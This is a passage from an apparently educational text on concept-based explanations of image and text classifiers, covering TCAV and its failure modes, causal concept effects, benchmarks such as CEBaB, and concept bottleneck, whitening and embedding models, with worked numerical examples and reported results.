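The high TCAV score for grade 1 does not by itself explain the errors. It means that more of this sign raises the network's output for grade 1, which alone would make the network less likely to answer 2. Explaining the errors would also require knowing whether the sign raises the output for grade 2 even more. The case shows how an expert can use TCAV to spot something worth investigating, but nobody changed the model to see whether its grades improved.

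### When a concept is not a single direction

A concept activation vector assumes that a flat boundary separates examples with the concept from examples without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, point out that a network has no particular reason to arrange its activations this way, since its training only has to separate the classes. Their example has four classes: tigers and zebras, which are striped, and lions and cows, which are not. Suppose that the activations of each class cluster around one corner of a square:

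| | a₂ = 1 | a₂ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| **a₁ = 1** | Tiger | Lion |
| **a₁ = −1** | Cow | Zebra |

A straight line can cut off any one corner, so each class is easy to recognise. But no line separates the two striped animals from the other two. The classifier's score, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + b, would have to be positive for the tiger and the zebra and negative for the lion and the cow. Each pair's scores add up to 2b, so b would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible.

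Crabbé and van der Schaar represent a concept as a region instead of a direction. They train a classifier with a kernel, a function that measures how close two activation vectors are, so the boundary of the region can be curved. A new picture counts as striped if its activations are close to those of striped examples, whichever cluster those examples belong to. Their score, TCAR, is the share of a class's pictures whose activations fall inside the region.

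They compared both scores with the share of each class that has the concept according to human labels. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Dataset | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeat recordings | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| CUB | 0.86 | 0.52 |

The curved boundaries were clearly more accurate than flat ones at detecting concepts, especially in later layers. The table is weaker evidence that TCAR is the better explanation, because it compares the scores with how often a concept is present, which is what TCAR measures. TCAV measures whether more of the concept would raise the class score. For example, TCAV linked yellow wings to the American crow, which has none. The vector may be wrong, but it could also be true that more yellow in the wings would raise this network's score for the crow.

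Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, keep the idea of sensitivity and let the direction vary from picture to picture. They copy the network, keep the lower layers fixed, and retrain the upper layers to predict the concept. This gives a curved function c(a) for "striped" alongside the zebra score h(a). If there were only one activation, the chain rule would give the change in h per unit of c as h′(a)/c′(a). With many activations, their formula for one concept is

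CG = (∇c · ∇h) / ‖∇c‖²

If c is linear, ∇c is the same vector everywhere, and CG has the same sign as the TCAV sensitivity. Otherwise ∇c depends on the picture, and is the direction in which that picture would become more striped most quickly.

In an artificial task where the concepts were sine functions of the input and the correct sensitivities were known, the mean squared error was 0.0036 for concept gradients and 0.0347 for the best concept activation vectors. On CUB, Bai and colleagues ranked the 112 concepts for each photograph and checked how many of the bird's labelled concepts were in the top 30. With Inception-v3, the top 30 included 98% of the labelled concepts when ranked by concept gradients and 73% when ranked by TCAV.

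Again, a method can score well on the CUB test by listing the concepts that are present, whether or not the network relies on them. Bai and colleagues also tried computing the gradients for all the concepts jointly, to account for how the concepts are related, but this version found only 31%. Their own example shows that separate and joint calculations can give very different results. In it, the answer is y = x₀ + x₁, and the concepts are c₀ = x₀ and c₁ = x₀ + 0.1x₁. Each concept has a positive effect of about 1 when considered alone, but together they give y = 10c₁ − 9c₀, so raising c₀ while c₁ stays fixed lowers the answer. Both calculations are correct, and an analyst has to decide whether the other concepts should be free to change when measuring the effect of one.

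## Does the network use the concepts that are found in it?

A concept activation vector for "striped" shows that a classifier can tell striped pictures from others by a layer's activations. It is tempting to conclude that the network calls an animal a zebra because of its stripes, but that runs together three claims:

- **Decoding:** a probe can predict the concept from the activations.
- **Sensitivity:** the score for a class changes when the activations move along the probe's direction.
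- **Causal effect:** the network's answer changes when the concept changes in the input and everything else stays the same.

TCAV measures sensitivity, while people who ask for an explanation usually want to know the causal effect.

### Red and green bars

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, trained a network to identify whether the bar in a picture was horizontal or vertical. Each bar was red or green, and in one version of the data, 90% of the vertical bars were green and 90% of the horizontal bars were red. With enough training data, the network still learned to ignore colour, and its answer stayed the same when the researchers recoloured a bar. The causal effect of colour was therefore zero, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0, the highest possible.

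A layer with two activations is enough to show how this can happen. Let a₁ be 1 for vertical bars and −1 for horizontal ones, let a₂ be 1 for green and −1 for red, and let the score for "vertical" simply be a₁. A probe can decode colour perfectly from a₂, but recolouring a bar does not change the score. Now suppose that an analyst computes a vector for "green" as a difference of means, using the biased data with equal numbers of vertical and horizontal bars:

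| | Average a₁ | Average a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Green bars | 0.8 | 1 |
| Red bars | −0.8 | −1 |

The difference is (1.6, 2), or (0.62, 0.78) when scaled to length 1. The gradient of the score is (1, 0), so the sensitivity is 0.62 for every picture and the TCAV score is 1. Decoding and sensitivity both hold, although there is no causal effect. If all four kinds of bar were equally common, the average a₁ would be 0 for both colours, so the vector would be (0, 1), the sensitivity would be 0, and only decoding would hold.

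A classifier would avoid the mistake in this example, because it can separate the colours using a₂ alone. But real activations rarely follow one attribute so cleanly. If a₂ were a noisy measure of colour, the classifier could improve its accuracy by also using orientation, and its vector would tilt towards a₁ too.

### A classifier's direction and the concept's direction

Classifiers can also go wrong when nothing is correlated with the concept. Suppose that a crest on a bird raises a₁ by 1, and that the brightness n of the photograph raises both activations equally. With c = 1 for a crest and c = 0 for none,

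a₁ = c + n, a₂ = n

The best way to detect a crest is to compute a₁ − a₂ = c, which cancels out the brightness. The classifier's direction is therefore (0.71, −0.71), although adding a crest moves the activations along (1, 0). If a species' score is a₁ + 2a₂, adding a crest raises it by 1. But the score's sensitivity along the classifier's direction is 0.71 − 1.41 ≈ −0.71, so a crest would count against the species under TCAV.

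In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) call signals like n distractors. They use a similar two-dimensional example to show that distractors can make TCAV scores arbitrary, and they recommend the difference of means. If the photographs with and without crests are equally bright on average, n cancels out and the difference is (1, 0).

One test compared two ways of computing concept vectors for TCAV on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds. Each of its ten classes had one defining part, such as a particular wing, and all the other parts were random. An accurate network had to use the defining part, so a TCAV score near 0.5 would be wrong. Vectors computed as a difference of means gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible on all three networks tested, while vectors from classifiers did so on only one.

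A second test changed the network itself. Pahde and colleagues added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma pictures in a collection of skin photographs and trained a network on the collection. When they put the timestamp on every test picture, accuracy fell from 84% to 54%, so the network relied on it. They then retrained the network with a penalty on its sensitivity along the timestamp's vector. With the difference of means as the vector, accuracy on the stamped pictures rose to 73%, while none of the four kinds of classifier vector raised it above 60%. The difference-of-means vector was evidently closer to what the network used. Removing the shortcut also lowered accuracy on clean pictures, from 84% to 76%.

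This is a good reason to prefer the difference of means for measuring sensitivity, but the method only works if the distractors are unrelated to the concept. FunnyBirds guarantees this by choosing the other parts at random. In the example with the bars, orientation and colour were correlated, and the difference of means was the method that failed. Pahde and colleagues leave correlated concepts to future work. They also note that classifiers remain better at deciding whether a concept is present, which is what a post-hoc bottleneck needs.

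### Entangled concepts

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) studied correlated concepts using Elements, a set of artificial pictures of coloured and textured shapes created for this purpose. In one version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In another, only triangles could be red. The class "striped triangles" depends on stripes and triangles, and in the first version only those two concepts had high scores across several layers. In the second version, "red" also had a high score.

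They attribute this to the vectors for "red" and "triangle" having become more alike. As evidence that the network did not use red, they report that it correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with a striped triangle. This shows that the network doesn't need red, but it could still use red as extra evidence, because anything red and striped in these data is always a striped triangle. Testing the network on a red striped square would show whether it does.

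A concept's vector can also encode the absence of other concepts. Each object in Elements has only one colour, and the vectors for different colours often pointed partly away from each other. Moving along "red" therefore also means moving away from "blue" and "green".

Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing the cosine similarity between each pair of concept vectors and comparing the results with what people know about the concepts. If two concepts that should be unrelated have similar vectors, a high score for one may be due to the other.

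### Layers and positions

TCAV scores for the same concept can differ between layers. In one network, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although the concept vectors in every layer were more than 93% accurate. In a network trained on ordinary photographs, "striped" raised the score for tigers in a late layer but not in earlier ones.

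Nicolson and colleagues proved that this is hard to avoid. Let f be the part of the network between two layers. A vector v₁ in the first layer and a vector v₂ in the second have the same effect on every picture only if

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

for all activations a. Apart from an unlikely exception involving repeating functions, this requires f to be linear, and the simple function that turns negative numbers into zero already breaks it. If a step along v₁ adds 1 to a unit's input, a picture where that input was 3 goes to 4, but a picture where it was −2 goes to −1, and the unit's output stays at 0. No single v₂ can match both.

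To measure how often layers disagree, they gave each pair of a concept and a class a consistency score. It is 1 if the significant results from all layers point the same way and 0 if they are evenly split. The average was 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 on photographs. Only 5.5% of the pairs on Elements and 2.1% on photographs were evenly split, but 23% and 14% scored 0.5 or less. A pair scores 0.5 if one layer out of four points the other way. The researchers think that the layers represent different aspects of a concept. If so, both results for "cross" could be correct, but neither shows whether crosses count for or against a solid red square overall. They recommend testing several layers, which at least reveals the disagreement.

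Position causes a similar problem. Convolutional layers preserve information about position, so if all the example pictures have stripes on the left, the vector will represent "stripes on the left". An analyst can check for this by arranging the vector's entries in the layer's grid and measuring their size at each position. Nicolson and colleagues also used position-specific vectors to test whether a network's response to stripes depended on where they were. For the class "striped triangles on the left", it did, as it should. Stripes on the left had high scores, and stripes on the right mostly had no significant effect.

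### The same network with different examples

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one scene classifier twice, using two parts of Broden, ADE20k and Pascal. From each part, they computed concept activation vectors for 32 concepts that are fairly common in the combined data. Vectors from both sources recognised their concepts well, but the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was only about 0.08. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions have a similarity near 0, so the two vectors for "bag" or "rock" were nearly unrelated.

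Network Dissection had the same problem. It gave 60 of 123 units very different names depending on whether it used ADE20k or Pascal, and it labelled one unit a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. A third method, which predicts the classifier's answers from the concept labels, listed "dog" among the main concepts for cornfields with Pascal but not with ADE20k. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

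The network was the same each time, so the differences must come from the examples. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using concept pictures that resemble the network's training data, though they acknowledge that few labelled collections exist. The robust vectors that Tětková and colleagues obtained from knowledge graphs partly address this dependence on the examples. They also found that a concept and its sub-concepts had similar vectors, which would be unlikely if the vectors were mostly due to chance in sampling. But results could still differ greatly between collections that people built for other purposes, even if one careful procedure gives stable results.

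The examples can also be manipulated. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2022) shows that subtle changes to a concept's example pictures can make stripes seem unimportant for zebras, or corgis important for honeycombs. This is less of a risk for analysts who collect and keep their own examples. But Brown and Kvinge also found that random noise in the examples lowered the average sensitivity of the zebra score to stripes from 0.90 to 0.62 in one layer, although it made almost no difference in two others.

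### Concepts that are harder than the class

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the concepts used to explain a class are often harder to recognise than the class itself. They therefore doubt that a network first recognises a toilet and a shower and then infers "bathroom" from them, as explaining the room by these objects suggests. They measured ease of recognition by average precision, adjusted for how common each concept or class is. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, but the five concepts that a published method used to explain it scored between 9.6% (screen door) and 39.9% (toilet). The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. On CUB, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

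The comparison favours the classes somewhat. Their scores come from a network trained to recognise them, while the concepts' scores come from only a linear classifier on the activations of a network trained for something else. Using activations from a scene network made no significant difference, but that network had not been trained on the concepts either. A network could also respond to the tiles and chrome around a shower without reliably detecting showers. Still, a concept that nobody can decode well from the activations is unlikely to be the reason for an accurate answer.

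The same paper tested how many concepts people can handle. It divided 125 online participants into groups that saw either explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts or ten example pictures per class. Participants in the concept groups marked which concepts a picture contained, and everyone guessed which of four classes the network had predicted.

| Explanation | Concepts in the picture that people found | Correct guesses | Median time per picture |
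|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example pictures | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

Ramaswamy and colleagues set an upper limit of 32 concepts, mainly because 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. The limit reflects what participants liked; they predicted the network's answer about as well with 32 concepts as with 8, and nobody did the task with more. The participants also knew little about machine learning, and a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list. More worryingly, participants predicted the network's answer barely better with concepts than with example pictures.

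### Measuring the causal effect

Indirect tests of explanations have misled researchers before. Kumar (2026), in *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations*, notes that heatmaps did well on stand-in measures, such as whether the important pixels lay in the foreground, before closer checks showed they were unfaithful. A more direct test is to change the concept and see what the network does.

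Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect as

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

where f(I) is the network's output for picture I, C is the concept, and E is the average over pictures. The term do(C = 1) means that someone makes the concept present and leaves everything else alone, which is different from selecting pictures that already have it. In the example with the bars, 90% of green bars and 10% of red bars are vertical, so comparing existing pictures gives a difference of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Recolouring each bar gives 0.

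For most photographs nobody can change just one concept, so Goyal and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder to draw pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept. They checked it on three datasets where they could also make the change themselves. One was the bars, and another was a set of coloured digits. For the third, they pasted the same object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, and the network had to tell the two kinds of room apart. These are some of the results for the bars and the rooms:

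| Concept | Share of each class with the concept | True effect | Effect from generated pairs | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 60% of horizontal, 40% of vertical bars | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Red | 99% of horizontal, 1% of vertical bars | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Object | 60% of bathrooms, 40% of showers | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Object | 99% of bathrooms, 1% of showers | 0.69 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The TCAV score in the first row is a mistake, because the network ignored colour and the score should have been near 0.5. A score of 1.00 next to an effect of 0.58 is not in itself a mistake, since TCAV does not measure the size of an effect.

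If cars and bicycles usually appear together, a generator of image pairs may draw a car whenever someone asks for a bicycle, and the measured effect will then combine the effects of both. A second version of the method, which alters real pictures instead of generating both pictures in a pair, estimated the effect of red at 0.30 when the true effect was 0.58. Goyal and colleagues therefore propose two checks. The class itself, treated as a concept, should have a large effect, and a made-up concept assigned at random should have none. On coloured digits, the class had an effect of 0.152, out of a maximum of 0.2, and the random concept had an effect of 0.003. A generator that fails these checks is probably unusable, but one that passes can still be wrong about a particular concept.

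### Restaurant reviews edited by people

Text is easier to edit than photographs, and people can edit it without a generator. Abraham and D'Oosterlinck (2022) used this to build *CEBaB*, a benchmark for concept-based explanations of language models. Its four concepts are food, service, ambiance and noise. According to *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022), it began with 2,299 restaurant reviews. Writers then edited each review to change a single concept, for example by turning a negative opinion of the food into a positive one, which brought the total to 15,089 texts. Five crowd workers rated each text from one to five stars, and five judged each of the four concepts as positive, negative or unknown, for a total of about 377,000 judgments.

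To measure how what a review says about food affects a model that predicts the rating, a researcher runs the model on the original review and on a version with that content edited, then subtracts one output from the other. The average difference over many pairs estimates the causal effect. An explanation method can then be judged by its error in estimating the same effect. Abraham and D'Oosterlinck used this test to compare a range of methods that rest on different assumptions.

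The edits only approximately isolate a single concept. Changing "the fish was cold" to "the fish was wonderful" may also make the whole review sound warmer, and a model that responds to tone will then appear more sensitive to comments about food than it is. The five independent judgments can reveal an edit that also changed what readers think of the service, but they are less useful for detecting changes that none of the four concepts covers.

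### Concepts that cause other concepts

Changing one concept while holding the others fixed can be the wrong comparison. A person who grows older may also turn grey, so the effect of age on a classifier could include the effect of grey hair. Analysts using concept gradients also had to decide whether other concepts were free to change. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, December 2025) proposed making this choice explicit with a diagram of which concepts cause which. When a user changes one concept, the diagram determines how likely the others are to change with it, and an image generator produces the resulting faces for the classifier.

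Their measure is the probability of sufficiency. For a concept c that is absent and an answer ŷ that is currently 0, it is

PS = P(ŷ would be 1 if c were set to 1 | c = 0, ŷ = 0)

One classifier sorted the celebrity faces in CelebA into young and old. Adding grey hair to faces it had classified as young changed its answer for 58% of the men and 18% of the women. Adding glasses almost never changed the answer.

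A second classifier predicted CelebA's label "attractive". Bjøru and colleagues compared their measure with TCAV on faces that it had classified as unattractive:

| Change | TCAV, women | TCAV, men | Sufficiency, women | Sufficiency, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add arched eyebrows | 0.995 | 0.977 | 0.034 | 0.003 |
| Remove arched eyebrows | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.085 | 0.214 |

Part of the gap arises because TCAV and sufficiency measure different things. If arched eyebrows raised every score slightly but changed no answers, TCAV would be 1 and sufficiency 0, and both would be right. This difference does not explain why removing arched eyebrows changed more answers than adding them. The two rows cover different people, but TCAV may well have the wrong sign, perhaps because its vector for arched eyebrows also reflects attributes that often accompany them.

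The causal figures are also an imperfect standard. A language model helped decide which concepts cause which, and the researchers checked the generated faces only by looking at them. They note that the generator can make a face slightly younger or older while changing something else, which could be enough to change the answer for someone near the boundary. The generated grey hair also looked less realistic than the other changes, which may have inflated its effect.

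### What a checked score can support

If a TCAV score is high in several layers and with more than one set of example pictures, and the vector differs from those of related concepts, there is good evidence that the class score rises along a direction that roughly matches the concept. There is also good reason to go on and change the concept itself. The result doesn't show how large the effect is or whether any answers would change. A low score supports even less, because the network may use the concept while the vector points the wrong way, as in the example with the crest.

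Nicolson and colleagues show how much the checks can matter in medicine. They trained a network to recognise melanoma and tested concepts that dermatologists use, such as irregular streaks and irregular blood vessels. Irregular features raised the score for melanoma, many results agreed across layers, and irrelevant things like rulers and dark picture corners often had no significant effect. Without further checks, someone might have concluded from these results that the network worked much like a dermatologist.

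But the vectors for the medical concepts were only 60–75% accurate, even after Nicolson and colleagues replaced the random contrast pictures with pictures labelled as lacking the feature. Vectors with opposite meanings were often the most similar. For example, the vector for regular blood vessels resembled the vector for irregular vessels more than any other, possibly because both used the same contrast pictures. The researchers concluded that the medical scores could not be interpreted. They found weak evidence that the network was sensitive to dark corners, and the results for rulers contradicted each other between layers. They still think concept activation vectors are worth using with these checks.

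A simple further test for a ruler is to paste one into the photographs. Pahde and colleagues did this with adhesive bandages, which appear in some pictures in the same skin collection. Pasting a bandage into every test picture lowered one network's accuracy from 84% to 79%, a much smaller drop than the timestamp had caused. The concepts that matter most to a dermatologist, such as irregular blood vessels, are harder to add convincingly, so testing them this way depends on how well a generator can draw them.

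## How is a network trained to decide through concepts?

Developers build a concept bottleneck model to rely on concepts from the start, rather than testing indirectly for that reliance by pasting things into photographs.

### From attributes to bottlenecks

Koh and colleagues trace this design to two papers from 2009. Kumar, Berg and colleagues used attributes to decide whether two photographs of faces show the same person. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling used them to identify animals, including kinds that did not appear in the training pictures. As with Harnad's zebra, a description is enough to recognize an animal if each attribute in it has a detector. Suppose zebras have stripes and hooves, while tigers have stripes but no hooves. If the detectors give a new picture 0.9 for stripes and 0.8 for hooves, a program can multiply the probabilities that fit each description. The zebra gets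 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the tiger gets 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.18.

Networks that predict the answer directly from pixels soon became more accurate than these early systems, and researchers came to think that using concepts reduces accuracy. Attributes remained popular mainly for tasks with few training examples. Around 2018, researchers began using them again in deep networks for particular tasks, such as diagnosing retinal diseases. In 2020, Koh and colleagues studied the general design under the name "concept bottleneck model". Interest has grown quickly since. *What's in the Bottle?* (2026), a survey by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, covers two papers from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

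### Three ways to train

To turn an ordinary network into a bottleneck model, developers resize one of its layers to k units, one per concept, and train each unit to match its concept's labels. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. L_Y is the loss on the answer, and L_C is the loss on one concept. For a yes-or-no concept that is present, the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives it. This loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. Only about one in ten of the bird labels is "present", so Koh and colleagues gave the "present" labels more weight to keep the units from mostly answering "absent".

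They compared three ways of training the concept predictor g and the answer predictor f. All sums run over the training examples, and j indexes the concepts.

- **Independent:** f learns from the true concept labels, and g learns separately to predict those labels. The two parts meet only when the finished model gets a new picture.

  minimise Σ L_Y(f(c), y) over f, and Σ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ) over g

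- **Sequential:** g learns first, in the same way. Then f learns from the scores that g produces.

  minimise Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) over f, with g fixed

- **Joint:** both parts learn at once.

  minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)] over f and g

Sequential training lets f adapt to g's mistakes. If g often confuses red with rufous, f can learn to put less weight on both. Joint training also lets g change its scores to make the answer more accurate, and λ limits how far the scores can differ from the labels. The model becomes an ordinary network as λ approaches 0, and joint training approaches sequential training as λ grows very large.

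Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high. This was 1 for the knee x-rays and 0.01 for the birds. The total weight on concepts differs less than λ does, because the formula adds up the losses of all the concepts. The 112 bird concepts have a total weight of 1.12, and the ten knee concepts have a total weight of 10.

### Correcting a concept

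Suppose that a model decides whether a bird belongs to some species from two concepts, "hooked beak" and "green wing". Its answer score is

score = 3 × beak + 1 × wing − 2

and the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns this into a probability. For one photograph, the concept scores are 0.2 for the beak and 1 for the wing. The answer score is 0.6 + 1 − 2 = −0.4, and the probability is 0.40. A birder looks at the picture, sees that the beak is hooked, and changes its score to 1. The answer score becomes 3 + 1 − 2 = 2, and the probability rises to 0.88.

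This is an intervention, and it needs no retraining. It can also explain the decision: the model rejected the species because it gave the beak a low score. Gradients aren't needed to find this reason, because f receives only these two numbers.

An intervention changes a value inside the model, not anything in the world. In Koh and colleagues' example, swelling may accompany arthritis without causing it, so reducing a patient's swelling would not cure the arthritis. Correcting a wrong swelling score can still make the model's arthritis grade more accurate.

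Interventions on the bird models were more complicated than this example. In the sequential and joint versions, f receives unbounded scores, taken before the logistic function maps them to the range from 0 to 1. No such score naturally means "certainly present", so the researchers used the 95th percentile of a concept's scores in training, and the 5th percentile for "absent". They also corrected groups of related concepts together, since a person who identifies the wing's colour answers every question about that colour.

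### The first results

Koh and colleagues measured error on the bird task as the share of photographs assigned to the wrong species, and error on the knee task as the root mean square error on a severity scale from 0 to 3. In a separate experiment, they changed the backgrounds of the bird photographs between training and testing.

| Model | Knee error | Bird error | Bird error, shuffled backgrounds |
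|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.482 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.496 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.482 |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.175 | 0.627 |

These networks are old and small by current standards, but their results showed that deciding through concepts need not reduce accuracy much. The joint and sequential models did slightly better than the standard network on the knee task, and the difference was larger than the variation between training runs. The sequential model also matched the standard network there with only about a quarter of the data. The standard network did better on the bird task.

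The knee task suits a bottleneck unusually well, because radiologists use the same findings when they assign the grade. Koh and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why concepts can save data. They compare an independent bottleneck with a standard model when both are linear, the d input features follow a normal distribution, and the number of examples grows without limit. The excess error is how far a model's error lies above the lowest possible, and

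excess error of bottleneck / excess error of standard ≤ ((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where σ_Y² and σ_C² are the variances of the noise in the answers and in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input features, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the ratio is at most 0.11/1.1 = 0.1. If the concepts are as noisy as the answers, the limit rises to about 0.5. So concepts help most when they are few and people can label them more reliably than the answer. Real image networks are not linear, so the formula is only a guide.

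Interventions lowered the error on the knee task much more than the choice of model did. Correcting just two concepts reduced it from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The researchers always corrected the concepts in the same order, starting with the one that had helped most on a separate set of x-rays. Error on the bird task also fell substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of concepts, perhaps because the order was random and many corrections were irrelevant to the bird being classified.

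The independent model benefited most from corrections. It was slightly worse than the other two models without them, but had the lowest error when all ten knee concepts were corrected. Its f had learned from true concept labels, which are also what an intervention supplies. Interventions helped less when the researchers replaced the small network they used for f on the knee data with a single linear layer, and the researchers could not explain why.

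In these experiments, a program made the corrections, not a radiologist or birder. It inserted the recorded label each time, so every correction was right by definition. The workers in Collins and colleagues' study, who sometimes introduced new errors, are a more realistic guide to what people would do.

For the background test, Koh and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture of a place. During training, each species had its own kind of place, such as the sky for all robins. They then reassigned the places for the test, so that robins might stand on grass. The standard network got 62.7% of the birds wrong and the joint model 48.2%.

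The likely reason is that many species share a concept. Birds with black wings appear against many backgrounds, so the background is a poor clue to "black wing", even though it identifies the species perfectly. But an error of 48.2% is still very high. A network that recognises the place can work out the species and, because every image of a species has the same concept labels, every concept too. Koh and colleagues warn that an arbitrary set of concepts would not make a model more robust, and that the benefit also depends on what changes between training and use.

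### Why a low concept weight made corrections harmful

In one joint model for the knees, trained with λ = 0.01 instead of 1, replacing the concept scores with the true values slightly increased the error. Koh and colleagues attribute this to the model's scores matching the true concepts less well.

A small calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose that a knee's severity is y = c + u, where c is the grade of its bone spurs and u is everything relevant that the concepts leave out. The network misjudges the spurs by an amount e, and training can let a share m of u into the score for bone spurs:

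ĉ = c + e + m·u

Let f simply pass this score on as the answer, and suppose that e and u average 0 and are unrelated. The average squared error of the answer is then E[e²] + (1 − m)²·E[u²], and that of the concept is E[e²] + m²·E[u²]. Joint training minimises the answer's error plus λ times the concept's error, which gives

m = 1/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1, half of u enters the score. With λ = 0.01, 99% of it does, and the unit named "bone spur" is really an estimate of severity (a case of leakage). A radiologist who replaces ĉ with the true c removes the mistake e, but also removes the useful information m·u. The error after the correction is E[u²], whatever λ was. If E[e²] = 0.9 and E[u²] = 1, the errors are as follows:

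| λ | Error before the correction | Error after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The model with the low λ is more accurate when nobody corrects its concept predictions, so λ is hard to choose by task accuracy alone. Koh and colleagues conclude that even task and concept accuracy together do not determine how well interventions will work.

### Concept whitening

A bottleneck model can use only the information its concepts express, and few lists of concepts are complete. Researchers have therefore looked for designs that keep the named concepts but also let the network use information they leave out.

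Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, leave the layer at its full size and line up some of its axes with concepts. Their module replaces a batch normalization layer and transforms the activations a in three steps:

1. Subtract the average μ, so that the activations centre on zero.
2. Multiply by a matrix W chosen so that every axis has variance 1 and no two axes are correlated. This is called whitening, and it requires WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations.
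3. Rotate the result with a matrix Q, so that example pictures of the first concept score as high as possible on the first axis, those of the second concept on the second axis, and so on.

The output is Qᵀ·W·(a − μ). Whitened activations stay white under any rotation, just as size and hue could be rotated into u and v without changing their distribution, so the labelled pictures are used to choose the rotation Q. The network trains on its main task with Q fixed, and after every 20 batches Q is updated using the concept examples. These examples can come from a separate dataset. For a network that classifies scenes, Chen and colleagues used objects cropped from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects.

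After a single extra pass through the training pictures, the four networks tested with whitening classified 365 kinds of scene with accuracy within one percentage point of the originals. Whitening also made the concepts easier to separate. The activations for pictures of two different concepts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.74 in an ordinary network and 0.05 in one with whitening. Training the same axes to classify the concepts without whitening left the similarity at about 0.74.

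The module also shows what a layer can represent. In an early layer, the pictures that ranked highest on the "airplane" axis had white or grey objects on a blue background. A photograph of a blue bed ranked higher on that axis than on the "bed" axis, and the order reversed in later layers. An axis is named after the concept it is trained to represent, but in an early layer it may capture only the colours associated with that concept.

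Whitening lets the classifier use every axis in a layer, so the concepts do not form a bottleneck. Chen and colleagues aligned only three to seven axes at a time, in layers with hundreds, and they say their method does not force the network to learn concepts as an intermediate step. They measure how much a class depends on a concept by shuffling the values on the concept's axis between pictures and seeing how much the loss grows. Shuffling the "airplane" values made airfields much harder to recognise and made no difference to bedrooms.

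Whitening also causes problems for concepts that often occur together. If most airplanes appear against the sky, accurate scores for "airplane" and "sky" have to be correlated, but whitening makes them uncorrelated. Chen and colleagues suggest giving related concepts a shared group of axes that are allowed to correlate, but leave this to future work.

### Concept embedding models

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, keep the bottleneck and widen it. Each concept gets two vectors of m numbers, computed from the picture. One vector, ĉ⁺, stands for the concept being present, and the other, ĉ⁻, for its being absent. A small classifier looks at both and estimates the probability p̂ that the concept is present. The model then mixes the vectors:

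ĉ = p̂·ĉ⁺ + (1 − p̂)·ĉ⁻

The answer predictor f receives the mixed vectors of all the concepts. Suppose that for "white wing" ĉ⁺ = (2, 1), ĉ⁻ = (−1, 0) and p̂ = 0.1. The mixture is then (−0.7, 0.1). If a birder sees a white wing and sets p̂ to 1, f receives (2, 1) instead.

To prepare f for such changes, the method replaces each concept's p̂ with the true label a quarter of the time during training. Models trained without this step responded less well to corrections.

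| Task accuracy | No concepts | Ordinary bottleneck | Concept embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive or | 99.3% | 51.4% | 99.2% |
| CUB | 73.4% | 73.0% | 77.1% |
| CelebA | 26.8% | 25.1% | 30.6% |

The first row is an artificial task in which the answer is yes if exactly one of two concepts is present. The concepts determine the answer completely, and the ordinary bottleneck fails only because its f is linear, which was also the obstacle with the striped animals at opposite corners of the square. A slightly more complex f would solve the task without any vectors.

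The results on CelebA support the design better. Each class in that dataset is one combination of eight facial attributes, but the models received labels for only six. The vectors improve accuracy, presumably because they carry information about the other two attributes, or at least about more than the six labeled ones.

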